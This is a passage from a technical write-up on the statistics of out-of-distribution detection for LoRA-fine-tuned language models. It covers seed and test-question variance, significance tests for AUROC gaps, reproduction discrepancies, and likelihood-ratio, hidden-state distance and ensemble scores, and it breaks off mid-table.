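
### Four sources of variation

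| Source | What changes in a repeat | Does a spread over seeds include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | initial LoRA weights, order of the training questions, dropout | yes |
| Test questions | which ID and OOD questions are in the test sets | no |
| Implementation and hardware | code, padding, numerical precision, software versions | no |
| Benchmark pair | the fine-tuning benchmark and the OOD set | no |

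If a paper reports 0.631 ± 0.012 for three seeds, the 0.012 reflects only the variation between training seeds. All three runs used the same code, the same questions and the same two benchmarks. The ± is also ambiguous, because some papers report the standard deviation of the runs and others the standard error of their mean, which for three runs is smaller by a factor of 1.73.

The training seed can matter much more on unfamiliar inputs than on held-out questions from the training benchmark. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same inference task, changing only the seed. Accuracy on held-out examples stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on a test of whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor" ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Stable accuracy on OBQA therefore does not show that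 a model's behaviour on ARC is stable.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared several sources of variation and found that the sample of data usually caused more variation than the initial weights. They recommend varying as many sources as possible between runs, because a comparison that varies only the seed looks more precise than it is.

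### What three runs allow

Suppose the AUROCs from different seeds follow a normal distribution, and let *s* be the standard deviation of three of them. The 95% interval for the mean over all possible seeds is the observed mean ± 4.30*s*/√3, or ± 2.48*s*. The factor 4.30 comes from Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom. It is much larger than the 1.96 used for many runs because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread.

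The standard deviation *s* of three runs is a poor estimate of the true standard deviation σ. The ratio *s*²/σ² follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so the chance that *s* is less than half of σ is 1 − e^(−1/4), or 22%. The same distribution gives a 95% interval for σ from 0.52*s* to 6.3*s*. For a reported *s* of 0.010, that interval is 0.005 to 0.063.

| Runs | 95% interval for the mean | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
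|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 2.48*s* | 0.52*s* to 6.3*s* |
| 4 | ± 1.59*s* | 0.57*s* to 3.7*s* |
| 5 | ± 1.24*s* | 0.60*s* to 2.9*s* |
| 8 | ± 0.84*s* | 0.66*s* to 2.0*s* |
| 10 | ± 0.72*s* | 0.69*s* to 1.8*s* |

Going from three runs to five halves the width of the confidence interval for the mean, so the fourth and fifth runs are the most useful to add.

The table applies when *s* is calculated with the sum of squared deviations divided by the number of runs minus one. NumPy divides by the number of runs by default. For three runs, this makes the reported value 18% too small, and the interval becomes ± 3.04 times that value.

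### Two published gaps

For Llama3-8B, with ARC-Challenge as the OOD set, Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.631 (standard deviation 0.012) for the MAP baseline and 0.621 (0.006) for Laplace-LoRA. For Llama2-7B, with CSQA as the OOD set, they report 0.798 (0.046) for IB-EDL and 0.773 (0.021) for VID, and bold IB-EDL's value as the best.

Welch's test compares two means without assuming that both methods have the same spread. It divides the gap between the means by the standard error of that gap, √(*s*₁²/3 + *s*₂²/3), and compares the result with a t distribution whose degrees of freedom depend on the two spreads.

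| | MAP against Laplace-LoRA | IB-EDL against VID |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| Standard error of the gap | 0.0077 | 0.029 |
| t | 1.29 | 0.86 |
| Degrees of freedom | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 95% interval for the gap | −0.015 to 0.035 | −0.072 to 0.122 |
| p-value | 0.29 | 0.46 |

Neither gap is distinguishable from zero. The bold type correctly marks the highest mean, but these three runs give little reason to expect IB-EDL to beat VID again with new seeds.

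Welch's test treats the two sets of runs as independent, which may make its interval too wide. Laplace-LoRA starts from a finished MAP model, so if each Laplace-LoRA run used the weights of one MAP run, the two AUROCs probably rise and fall together. A paired test would then use the spread of the three differences. The paper does not list the separate runs, but its printed values are enough to calculate the best case for a paired test. If the two AUROCs were perfectly correlated, the differences would have a standard deviation of 0.012 − 0.006 = 0.006, and the 95% interval would run from −0.005 to 0.025. For IB-EDL and VID, the same best case gives −0.037 to 0.087. Both intervals include zero, so three runs are too few to settle either comparison, even with pairing.

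These results also don't show that the methods are equal. With the spreads of IB-EDL and VID, a tester would need about 33 unpaired runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.025. For the gap of 0.010 between MAP and Laplace-LoRA, about 15 runs of each would be enough. McNamara needed less than two hours per run for Llama3-8B on a desktop computer, and at that speed these tests would be slow but possible.

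Some gaps are far too large to be due to the seed. On ARC-Easy, the published AUROCs by uncertainty mass are 0.948 for IB-EDL and 0.748 for ordinary EDL, whose standard deviation is 0.022. But all the runs used the same wrong option count, which accounts for most of both values, so more seeds would have made the estimates more precise without correcting this error.

### The sample of test questions

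A different set of 500 OBQA questions would give a different AUROC even with the same trained model. Hanley and McNeil published the usual formula for this standard error in 1982. For an AUROC of *A*, with *m* ID and *n* OOD questions,

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*m* − 1)(Q₁ − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(Q₂ − *A*²)] / *mn*.

Q₁ is the probability that two random ID questions both get more confident scores than one random OOD question, and Q₂ is the probability that one random ID question gets a more confident score than each of two random OOD questions. Hanley and McNeil approximate Q₁ by *A*/(2 − *A*) and Q₂ by 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). These formulas are exact if the scores have exponential distributions and usually close otherwise.

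With an AUROC of 0.60, 500 OBQA questions and 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions, Q₁ is 0.429, Q₂ is 0.45 and the standard error is 0.015, which gives a 95% interval of 0.57 to 0.63. The 586,000 pairs are not independent, because each OBQA question appears in 1,172 of them, and one unusually hard question lowers the result in many pairs at once. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be only 0.0006.

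A larger OOD set helps less than one might expect:

| OOD set | OOD questions | Standard error at an AUROC of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| One small MMLU subject | 100 | 0.029 |
| MMLU mathematics | 470 | 0.018 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 0.015 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 0.014 |
| Unlimited | – | 0.013 |

The 500 OBQA questions alone contribute 0.013, and adding more ARC questions would not reduce this. The results for different OOD sets also share these OBQA questions. If the questions happen to be unusually easy, a model's AUROCs against ARC, CSQA and mathematics will probably all be too high, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experiments.

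For the published MAP baseline, the choice of questions contributes more uncertainty than the choice of seeds. The standard error is about 0.015 from the questions and 0.012/√3, or about 0.007, from the three seeds. The combined standard error is √(0.015² + 0.007²), or about 0.017. The printed spread across seeds therefore understates the total uncertainty, though part of the question error cancels out when comparing two methods on the same questions.

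Accuracy has the same problem. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compares nine ways of fine-tuning or calibrating a model in one code base, with four seeds each. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, averaged between 69.1% and 71.2% on OBQA depending on the method, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 points across seeds. An accuracy of 70% on 500 questions has a standard error of 2.0 points, about as large as the gap between the best and worst methods.

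### Comparing two detectors on the same questions

Two detectors evaluated on the same questions make many of the same mistakes, and a statistical test that accounts for this can detect smaller gaps between them. The usual choice is the 1988 test by DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, which gives each question a placement value. For an ID question, this is the share of OOD questions with less confident scores, and for an OOD question, the share of ID questions with more confident scores, with ties counting half. Averaging the placement values over either group gives the AUROC.

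In the table, detector 1 has the six maximum probabilities used earlier, and detector 2 has slightly different ones.

| Question | Score, detector 1 | Placement, detector 1 | Score, detector 2 | Placement, detector 2 | Difference in placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.95 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 |
| ID | 0.80 | 0.667 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.333 |
| ID | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| OOD | 0.85 | 0.333 | 0.80 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
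| OOD | 0.55 | 0.833 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.167 |
| OOD | 0.40 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0 |

The AUROCs are 0.722 and 0.889, so the gap is 0.167. To get its standard error, the tester takes the variance of the differences among the ID questions and divides it by their number, does the same for the OOD questions, adds the two results and takes the square root. Both variances are 0.0278, so the standard error is √(0.0278/3 + 0.0278/3) = 0.136. Treating the two AUROCs as independent would have given 0.294, more than twice as much. (Six questions are far too few for a real test, which relies on large samples.)

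On real test sets, the gain depends on how strongly the two AUROCs are correlated across different samples of questions. If each has a standard error of 0.015 and their correlation is 0.8, the gap between them has a standard error of 0.010, compared with 0.022 if they were independent. At that correlation, a gap of 0.02 would be just about detectable.

DeLong's test compares two trained models, not two training methods. One IB-EDL model may be reliably better than one VID model on any sample of questions, and the order may still reverse when both train again with new seeds. A bootstrap can include both sources:

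1. Draw as many seeds as there are, with replacement, from the available runs.
2. Draw 500 ID questions with replacement from the ID set, and separately draw a full-sized sample from the OOD set.
3. Compute each method's AUROC on those questions for each drawn seed, and average over the seeds.
4. Record the gap between the two averages.
5. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the recorded gaps as the interval.

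Both methods must use the same drawn questions in each repetition, or the comparison loses the benefit of pairing. They should also use the same drawn seeds if runs with the same seed share something, such as a fine-tuned model or a data order. The tester has to resample questions, not pairs, because the 586,000 pairs are not independent.

The bootstrap cannot make up for having only three seeds. Drawing three runs from three with replacement gives only ten possible combinations, and one draw in nine consists of the same run three times. On average, the variance of the resampled means is only two thirds of the unbiased estimate. A tester with three runs per method can trust such an interval to reflect variation between questions, but it understates variation between seeds.

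### When the same code gives a different answer

McNamara first reran the released code with the same wrong option count used for the published values, so the two sets of results can be compared directly. The table gives AUROCs for Llama3-8B.

| OOD set and score | EDL, published | EDL, rerun | IB-EDL, published | IB-EDL, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, uncertainty mass | 0.790 | 0.866 | 0.926 | 0.967 |
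| ARC-Easy, uncertainty mass | 0.748 | 0.855 | 0.948 | 0.961 |
| CSQA, uncertainty mass | 0.776 | 0.873 | 0.855 | 0.941 |
| ARC-Challenge, maximum probability | 0.820 | 0.879 | 0.889 | 0.937 |
| ARC-Easy, maximum probability | 0.788 | 0.871 | 0.881 | 0.933 |
| CSQA, maximum probability | 0.811 | 0.888 | 0.892 | 0.936 |

A single new run should vary more than a mean. Given three earlier runs with standard deviation s, the 95% range for one more run from the same process is the mean ± 4.30*s*√(1 + 1/3), or ± 4.97*s. IB-EDL's published AUROC by uncertainty mass on CSQA has a standard deviation of 0.006, so another run should fall between 0.825 and 0.885. The rerun gave 0.941, about 14 standard deviations above the mean. Seed variation as small as the three runs suggest can't plausibly explain this difference.

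For ordinary EDL on ARC-Easy, the gap is larger but the evidence is weaker. The three runs have a mean of 0.748 and a standard deviation of 0.022, which gives a range of 0.639 to 0.857 for a new run. The rerun's 0.855 is just inside that range. It is nearly five standard deviations from the mean, but it could still be due to seed variation because the estimate uses only three runs.

All twelve rerun values are higher than the published ones, but they come from only two trained models, so they are weaker evidence of a systematic difference than twelve independent values would be. If each model had an even chance of exceeding the published level, both would do so one time in four.

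On OBQA, the reruns' accuracies and calibration errors all fall within the range expected for one more run, although EDL's calibration error halved. The AUROC changed by up to 0.107, which a check of the reproduction's accuracy alone would have missed.

One known difference is numerical precision. Li and colleagues trained on Nvidia hardware in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. McNamara used 32-bit numbers on an Apple computer, because the EDL loss overflowed in float16, another 16-bit format, and training collapsed. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, while 32-bit numbers are about a millionth apart. Rounding at every step can make two training runs diverge even if they start from the same seed. If the logits are also in bfloat16 when the scores are computed, questions with nearly equal confidence may tie or change order. Nobody has measured how much of the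 gap this explains, since the reruns changed the hardware, the precision and the training run at once.

IB-EDL's score can depend heavily on the implementation. A seed fixes only the sequence of random numbers, so two programs that use the sequence differently will train different models from the same seed. With four options throughout, IB-EDL's AUROC by uncertainty mass against MMLU mathematics was 0.865 with the released code and 0.723 with the independent implementation. This difference of 0.142 is too large to come from the sample of questions, since the standard error of the gap is at most about 0.02. The same two models differed by only 0.044 in AUROC by maximum probability, so most of the discrepancy must come from the total evidence, which affects uncertainty mass but can't be recovered from the probabilities.

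The choice of implementation can also reverse a ranking. On four-option CSQA, ordinary EDL beat IB-EDL in the released code but lost to it in the independent implementation, whether the score was uncertainty mass or maximum probability.

As McNamara acknowledges, the corrected AUROCs are therefore less certain than the effect of the option count. Another training run might change EDL's corrected AUROC on ARC-Easy from 0.546 to 0.50 or 0.60.

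### A run-by-run comparison

*Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera, October 2026) uses a design that gets more information from three seeds. The paper is about how to choose the prior precision in Laplace-LoRA, a setting that limits the spread of the weights. The standard methods set it after fine-tuning, either from the training data alone (marginal likelihood) or by trying values on held-out data (validation search).

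Their method estimates it before fine-tuning, from the pretrained model's errors on the training examples. Fine-tuning applies one change in the weights to every example, so the errors on two examples should be related if the model's outputs on them respond similarly to a change in the weights. Let *r*_n be the error on example *n* and *g*_n the gradient, which describes how the output on that example responds. For two different examples *n* and *m*, the expected product of the errors is approximately

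E[*r*_n *r*_m] ≈ θ⟨*g*_n, *g*_m⟩,

where θ is the prior variance of each entry in the weight update and the angle brackets denote the inner product. A least-squares fit over all pairs of examples gives θ, and a short formula converts it into the prior precision. The estimate takes at most 40 seconds, compared with 30 to 40 minutes for fine-tuning.

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues tested this on text classification, not question answering. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, on three sentiment tasks (SST-2 and MR, which use film reviews, and CR, which uses customer reviews) and on AG News, which sorts news stories into four topics. For each task they trained on 64, 256, 1,024 and up to 4,096 examples, with three seeds, although two runs are missing. AG News served as the OOD set for the sentiment tasks, and SST-2 for AG News. The detection score was mutual information. Each model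 used the same label words for ID and OOD texts, so the number of options did not differ between them.

Within each run, the three ways of choosing the precision used the same fine-tuned weights and differed only in the value they chose. A lucky or unlucky seed therefore affected all three, so each run gave a matched comparison. On the sentiment tasks, the new method had a higher AUROC than validation search in 30 of 34 runs and a higher AUROC than marginal likelihood in all 34.

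The advantage over validation search could not have been detected from the printed averages. For SST-2 with 256 examples, the averages are 0.768 (standard deviation 0.042) and 0.739 (0.043), and Welch's test gives a t of 0.84. None of the twelve such comparisons in the sentiment tasks, one for each task and training size, would pass the test. Most of the spread came from differences in how well each fine-tuned model separated the texts, and comparing the methods run by run removes those differences.

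The 34 runs are not independent, because they come from only nine combinations of task and seed. For each seed, Kuśmierczyk and colleagues shuffled the training data and kept the first 64, 256, 1,024 or 4,096 examples, so the larger training sets contain the smaller ones. If the runs were independent coin tosses, the probability of 30 or more wins for either method would be about 6 in a million. Counting each combination once, the probability of a result as one-sided as marginal likelihood losing all nine would still be only 0.004. Counting only the three tasks, the probability of a result as one-sided as it losing all three would be 0.25, which is too high to support a claim about sentiment tasks in general.

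A count of wins also leaves out their size. The new method's average advantage over validation search was between 0 and 0.029, depending on the task and training size. On AG News, validation search was ahead at every training size, by 0.01 to 0.02. Marginal likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.360 there with 64 examples, but it had the highest with 4,096, at 0.946 compared with 0.904 for the new method. The design shows which method did better in these sentiment experiments, but not which will do better on another task.

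Each seed in this study also selects different training examples, except when the training set is the whole dataset, whereas every run in the OBQA comparisons trains on the same questions. Over three seeds, the AUROC of marginal likelihood on MR had a standard deviation of 0.204 with 64 training examples and 0.018 with 4,096. The spread at one training size may therefore be a poor guide to the spread at another.

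The ranking also depended on the training procedure. In another experiment, Kuśmierczyk and colleagues used the estimated precision as a penalty during fine-tuning instead of only afterwards. When they did this with little training data, marginal likelihood detected OOD texts better than their own method.

### More seeds, and a different choice of benchmarks

Bayesian Adaptation Gym, released in June 2026, puts nine methods in one code base to address differences between implementations. The methods include Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, ScalaBL, deep ensembles and temperature scaling, and all nine share the same training loop and evaluation code. Each reported value is a mean over four seeds. The settings specific to each method come from its original implementation, so the comparison may still favour methods whose settings suit the new models.

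Four seeds are enough to separate two methods in some comparisons but not in others. For Qwen3-0.6B fine-tuned on ARC-Challenge, calibration error was 8.4 points for temperature scaling and 4.5 for BLoB, both with a standard deviation of 0.9. Welch's test gives a t of 6.1, above the 2.4 needed for significance. On OBQA, the errors were 5.6 (standard deviation 1.6) and 5.2 (0.9), and t is 0.4, too small to distinguish the methods.

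One experiment repeats evaluation as well as training. It adds random noise to the images in SLAKE, a set of questions about medical scans included in the benchmark. Because the noise differs each time, the team evaluated each of the four trained models ten times and plotted the mean and interquartile range of the 40 results. These results are not independent, because each model contributes ten of them. If the variance is σ_t² between training runs and σ_e² between evaluations of one model, the variance of the overall mean is σ_t²/4 + σ_e²/40. More evaluations per model would shrink only the second term, and only more training runs would shrink the first.

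The benchmark's metrics are accuracy, calibration error, negative log-likelihood and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. It doesn't report AUROC for separating ID from OOD inputs, so its results don't show which method best detects unfamiliar questions. It includes models fine-tuned on OBQA and tested on a corrected version of MMLU, but its paper describes the usual OBQA tests against ARC and MMLU as a poor measure of behaviour under shift. Modern models already answer most of these questions correctly before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so performance depends mostly on what the model learned in pretraining.

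They prefer tasks where fine-tuning teaches the model something. In one, the model has to work out the output of a logic circuit, and fine-tuning raises accuracy from 38.7% to 84.2%. The same circuit can appear as a diagram or as a formula, which changes the form of the question but not the reasoning problem. Models fine-tuned on diagrams did well on formulas, but models fine-tuned on formulas did not do well on diagrams, so the result can depend on which set the model trains on.

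The choice of OOD set alone can also change which method scores higher. In McNamara's corrected results with the released code, scored by uncertainty mass, IB-EDL leads ordinary EDL by an average of 0.060 on the two parts of ARC but trails it by an average of 0.053 on CSQA and mathematics. Repeating the runs would shrink the standard errors, but the better method would still depend on which of these sets a paper tested.

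## Tests with other detection scores and other benchmark pairs

Most of the AUROCs so far come from models fine-tuned on OBQA and scored by the confidence or evidence behind their answers. Switching between confidence scores usually changes little. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers on three OOD sets, with thresholds set to accept 95% of ID images. Thresholds on maximum probability accepted 66.5% of the OOD images on average. Those on the largest logit, entropy and energy (the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits) each accepted more than 60%.

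One other kind of score measures how probable a text is under the model, and another measures where the text lies among the model's internal states. Neither divides by the number of answer options, so their formulas cannot introduce the mismatch that inflated the evidential scores.

### The likelihood ratio

A language model computes the likelihood of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Zhang and colleagues divide a text's likelihood under the base model by its likelihood under the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning should raise the likelihood of texts that resemble the training data more than the likelihood of other texts, so a small rise suggests an OOD text. The ratio is inverted here so that it rises with confidence, which leaves the AUROC unchanged.

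The ideal ratio discussed earlier requires the true OOD distribution, which a tester doesn't know, so the base model serves as a guess at it. Using the fine-tuned likelihood alone assumes that every string is equally likely as an OOD text. A base model trained on a vast amount of text is a better guess, because people write OOD questions in ordinary language too.

For question answering, the fine-tuned model first writes an answer, and the tester can then score four different pieces of text. Suppose the natural logarithms of the likelihoods are as follows:

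| Text scored | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | −30 | −26 | 4 |
| Answer, without the question | −20 | −14 | 6 |
| Question and answer together | −42 | −31 | 11 |
| Answer, given the question | −12 | −5 | 7 |

The log ratio for the question and answer together always equals the log ratio for the question plus the log ratio for the answer given the question. The answer score is not part of this sum because it treats the answer as a standalone text.

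An answer is included because questions are often too short to reveal much, and a specialised model may answer an unfamiliar question strangely. When Zhang and colleagues asked MetaMath, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for mathematics, whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, it calculated the percentage of states that have them and gave 30 as its final answer.

### Reversals between models

Zhang and colleagues tested MetaMath with two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, as ID sets. They also tested a legal model, law-chat, with CaseHOLD as the ID set, and a medical model, medicine-chat, with PubMedQA. The OOD sets were SQuAD 2.0 (questions about Wikipedia passages), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and PIQA (everyday physical tasks). By their definition, all of these are far shifts, because both the domain and the meaning change. The table gives AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter models.

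| ID set | OOD set | Question | Answer | Both | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.112 | 0.546 | 0.536 | 0.688 |
| GSM8K | BoolQ | 0.054 | 0.505 | 0.480 | 0.716 |
| GSM8K | PIQA | 0.976 | 0.961 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| MATH | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.653 | 0.739 |
| MATH | BoolQ | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.636 | 0.751 |
| MATH | PIQA | 0.968 | 0.921 | 0.987 | 0.988 |
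| CaseHOLD | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.205 | 0.392 |
| CaseHOLD | BoolQ | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.269 | 0.131 |
| CaseHOLD | PIQA | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.854 | 0.005 |
| PubMedQA | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.902 | 0.794 | 0.897 | 0.576 |
| PubMedQA | BoolQ | 0.927 | 0.801 | 0.907 | 0.352 |
| PubMedQA | PIQA | 1.000 | 0.861 | 1.000 | 0.247 |

The best detection score differs between the models. For the legal model against SQuAD 2.0, the answer score has an AUROC of 0.908 and the question score has 0.246. For the medical model against BoolQ, the question score is better, with 0.927 compared with 0.801 for the answer score. The score for the answer given the question is best in five of the six mathematics benchmark pairs, but for the legal model against PIQA it ranks nearly every pair of questions in the wrong order.

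The answer score has the highest AUROC only in the three legal pairs, although Zhang and colleagues write that it "consistently outperforms" the others. Its advantage is that its AUROC never falls below 0.505 in the table, while each of the other scores falls to 0.205 or below at least once.

The medical reversal also depends on the metric. Against BoolQ, the question score orders more pairs of questions correctly overall, but the answer score has a higher AUPR with OOD questions as positives (0.706 to 0.591) and a slightly lower false-positive rate at 95% recall (0.380 to 0.398).

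Each value is an average over five runs, reported without a spread. The tests used existing fine-tuned models, so the runs could vary the sampled answers but not the fine-tuning. The results therefore describe these four models (including a larger MetaMath) more than the training methods. The tests also use each ID benchmark to represent a whole domain. The legal model, for example, was trained on legal material, and CaseHOLD may resemble that material less than a held-out part of it would.

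The training objective may explain the mathematics results. Developers often compute the loss only on the answer tokens when they train a model to answer questions. This training doesn't directly raise the likelihood of the questions, so the useful signal should be in the likelihood of the answer given the question. The objective cannot explain the difference between the legal and medical models, which come from the same project and presumably had the same kind of training.

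In the OBQA experiments, the answer is a single letter. A letter scored without the question always has the same likelihood ratio, so the answer score could take only four values. There is also little reason to expect a useful question score, because the model is trained only on the letters. The score for the answer given the question would still vary, since it compares the fine-tuned model's confidence in its letter with the base model's confidence in the same letter.

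### Choosing a score without OOD data

A user who picks the best column after seeing the AUROCs has used the OOD labels to choose the score. Without them, the user can create an artificial shift from the fine-tuning data:

1. Divide the training questions by subject and set one subject aside.
2. Fine-tune on the rest.
3. Compare each score on held-out questions from the training subjects with its values on the missing subject.
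4. Repeat with other subjects and choose the score with the highest average AUROC, or with the highest minimum if a bad failure would be costly.

This needs extra fine-tuning runs, and because the missing subject shares its format with the others, the result applies mainly to near shifts.

The user can also check whether fine-tuning raised the likelihood of held-out ID questions. If it didn't, there is no obvious reason to expect the question score to work. An increase isn't enough, because the likelihood of OOD questions may have risen even more.

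Another option is to choose the score on an unrelated public benchmark, even one unlike the questions that will arrive in use. In the table above, using the best score on BoolQ for each ID set would lower AUROC on SQuAD 2.0 and PIQA by at most 0.004 compared with the best choice for each. Choosing the score on PIQA would work less well. With GSM8K as the ID set, scoring both texts together does best on PIQA, but its AUROC is 0.152 below the best on SQuAD 2.0 and 0.236 below the best on BoolQ. Three of the four scores exceed 0.97 on PIQA with that ID set, so PIQA barely distinguishes between them.

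### Distance in hidden states

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A tester can summarise a text by one such list, its embedding, and measure how far it lies from the embeddings of ID texts. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two embeddings. Mahalanobis distance also takes into account how much the ID embeddings vary in each direction:

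d(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the new embedding, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the ID embeddings. Suppose there are two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 4 and 1. An embedding that differs from the mean by 2 in the first coordinate has a distance of 2²/4 = 1, and one that differs by 2 in the second has a distance of 4. The second is more unusual because ID embeddings vary less in that direction.

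Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested both distances on text classification with LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters. They used the embedding of the last token and ran five seeds. For far shifts, the ID set was SST-2 film reviews or newsgroup posts, and the OOD sets came from other tasks. For near shifts, they split the types of banking or travel requests in the CLINC150 dataset into half ID and half OOD.

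| ID set, LLaMA-7B | Shift | Cosine, before fine-tuning | Maximum probability, before | Cosine, after fine-tuning | Maximum probability, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | far | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.993 | 0.947 |
| Newsgroups | far | 0.998 | 0.441 | 0.993 | 0.959 |
| Banking | near | 0.891 | 0.720 | 0.964 | 0.936 |
| Travel | near | 0.887 | 0.584 | 0.978 | 0.942 |

Cosine similarity performs better in every row, but only by 0.028 to 0.046 after fine-tuning. The much larger gaps before fine-tuning are weak evidence about answer confidence, because a model that has not been fine-tuned often fails to produce the class names whose probabilities the score uses.

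Liu and colleagues attribute the success of cosine similarity to how widely LLaMA's embeddings are spread. Pairs of CLINC150 sentences have an average cosine similarity of 0.47 in LLaMA-7B and 0.999 in RoBERTa, an older model whose embeddings nearly all point the same way. However, cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.998 for an unmodified RoBERTa with newsgroup posts as the ID set, so embeddings don't need to be widely spread when the shift is easy to detect.

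On near shifts, either the likelihood ratio or a distance score can do better. Zhang and colleagues compared their ratio from Llama2-7B with an earlier Mahalanobis method that uses ID class labels, averaging over five runs. On SNIPS, a set of requests to a voice assistant, the ratio scored 0.993 and the distance method 0.978. On CLINC150, the ratio scored 0.917 and the distance method 0.982. They suggest that CLINC150's 150 ID classes gave the distance method more information.

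Later work builds the embeddings differently. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average over tokens with a learned weighting. Without any OOD examples for training, this reduced the false-positive rate at 95% recall from 27.84% to 4.67% for a summarisation task, but only from 77.08% to 70.37% for English–French translation. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead relies on larger pretrained models, and its language tests use CLINC150 and film-review sentences. Neither paper's headline results show how well detection works between two question-answering benchmarks.

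### LoRA embeddings on medical questions

In *Beyond fine-tuning*, Salimbeni, Craighero and colleagues (2024) tested OOD detection on multiple-choice questions with four options. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and used MMLU subjects as OOD sets. They treated medical and biological subjects as near shifts, and computer science and law as far shifts.

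They compared two embeddings. One was the final layer's hidden state, averaged over tokens. The other came from inside LoRA. They collected the output of the small matrix A for every adapted matrix in every layer, joined the outputs into one list and averaged it over tokens. (The paper gives this list a length of 2,048, but the factors it lists, 32 × 2 × 16, multiply to 1,024.)

| Score | Clinical knowledge | Anatomy | College biology | Computer science | Law |
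|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.651 | 0.383 | 0.654 | 0.587 | 0.712 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.428 | 0.312 | 0.774 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis, LoRA | 0.814 | 0.733 | 0.890 | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.688 | 0.730 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, LoRA | 0.828 | 0.762 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.999 |

Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the text. Every distance score is nearly perfect on the two far sets, so ranking the scores there is not meaningful. Last-layer distance is worse than chance on anatomy and clinical knowledge, which means the exam questions from the fine-tuning benchmark tend to lie further from the training average than the new questions. The LoRA embedding raises both AUROCs by about 0.4.

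Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a background dataset, here PubMedQA, from the distance to the fine-tuning data. If both sets of embeddings follow normal distributions, this difference is a constant plus twice the logarithm of the background density divided by the ID density. It is therefore another likelihood ratio, with PubMedQA in place of the base model used earlier, and it depends on a suitable choice of background. Subtracting the background distance shrinks the LoRA embedding's advantage on anatomy to 0.032.

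The paper doesn't give the number of runs. With 100 OOD questions and a very large ID set, an AUROC of about 0.73 would have a standard error of 0.02 from sampling alone. Sampling error could therefore explain the anatomy gap of 0.032, but not the gains of 0.4. It is also unclear whether the improvement comes from LoRA or from the middle layers, because the LoRA embedding uses all 32 layers and the other embedding uses only the last. A comparison with ordinary hidden states from all the layers would have been fairer.

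### Ensembles and the two parts of uncertainty

An ensemble of LoRA models makes it possible to split the uncertainty in an answer into two parts. The entropy of the averaged prediction, called the total entropy, equals the average entropy of the separate predictions plus the mutual information. Researchers usually attribute the first part to noise in the data (aleatoric uncertainty) and the second to the model's lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Unfamiliar questions should mainly raise the mutual information.

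Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, fine-tuned ensembles of Mistral-7B on CSQA and on the social science and STEM parts of MMLU. They tracked total entropy and mutual information to assess how complex each dataset was and how well a model might do on its target domain. They aimed to describe what the models learned, so they did not rank detectors.

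Their datasets would suit such a ranking, however. Three fine-tuning sets give six ordered pairs of ID and OOD sets. The two MMLU parts share a source and a four-option format, so moving between them in either direction changes the subject but not the format. This would be a nearer shift than moving to or from CSQA, which has five options.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*, Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) tested both parts as detection scores, though not on question answering. To restrict fine-tuning to a small space of possible changes, they train only a small matrix R, inserted between LoRA's two matrices. They compute those two matrices from the frozen weights and hold them fixed. At rank 8, R has 64 entries, few enough to model how the uncertainties in different weights are related.

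They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. The OOD sets were SST-2 and MRPC, where the task is to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. Both differ from CoLA in task and source, so they are best regarded as far shifts. Every task has two classes, so total entropy and maximum probability rank inputs identically.

| Method | Score | MRPC | SST-2 |
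|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | total entropy | 0.67 | 0.75 |
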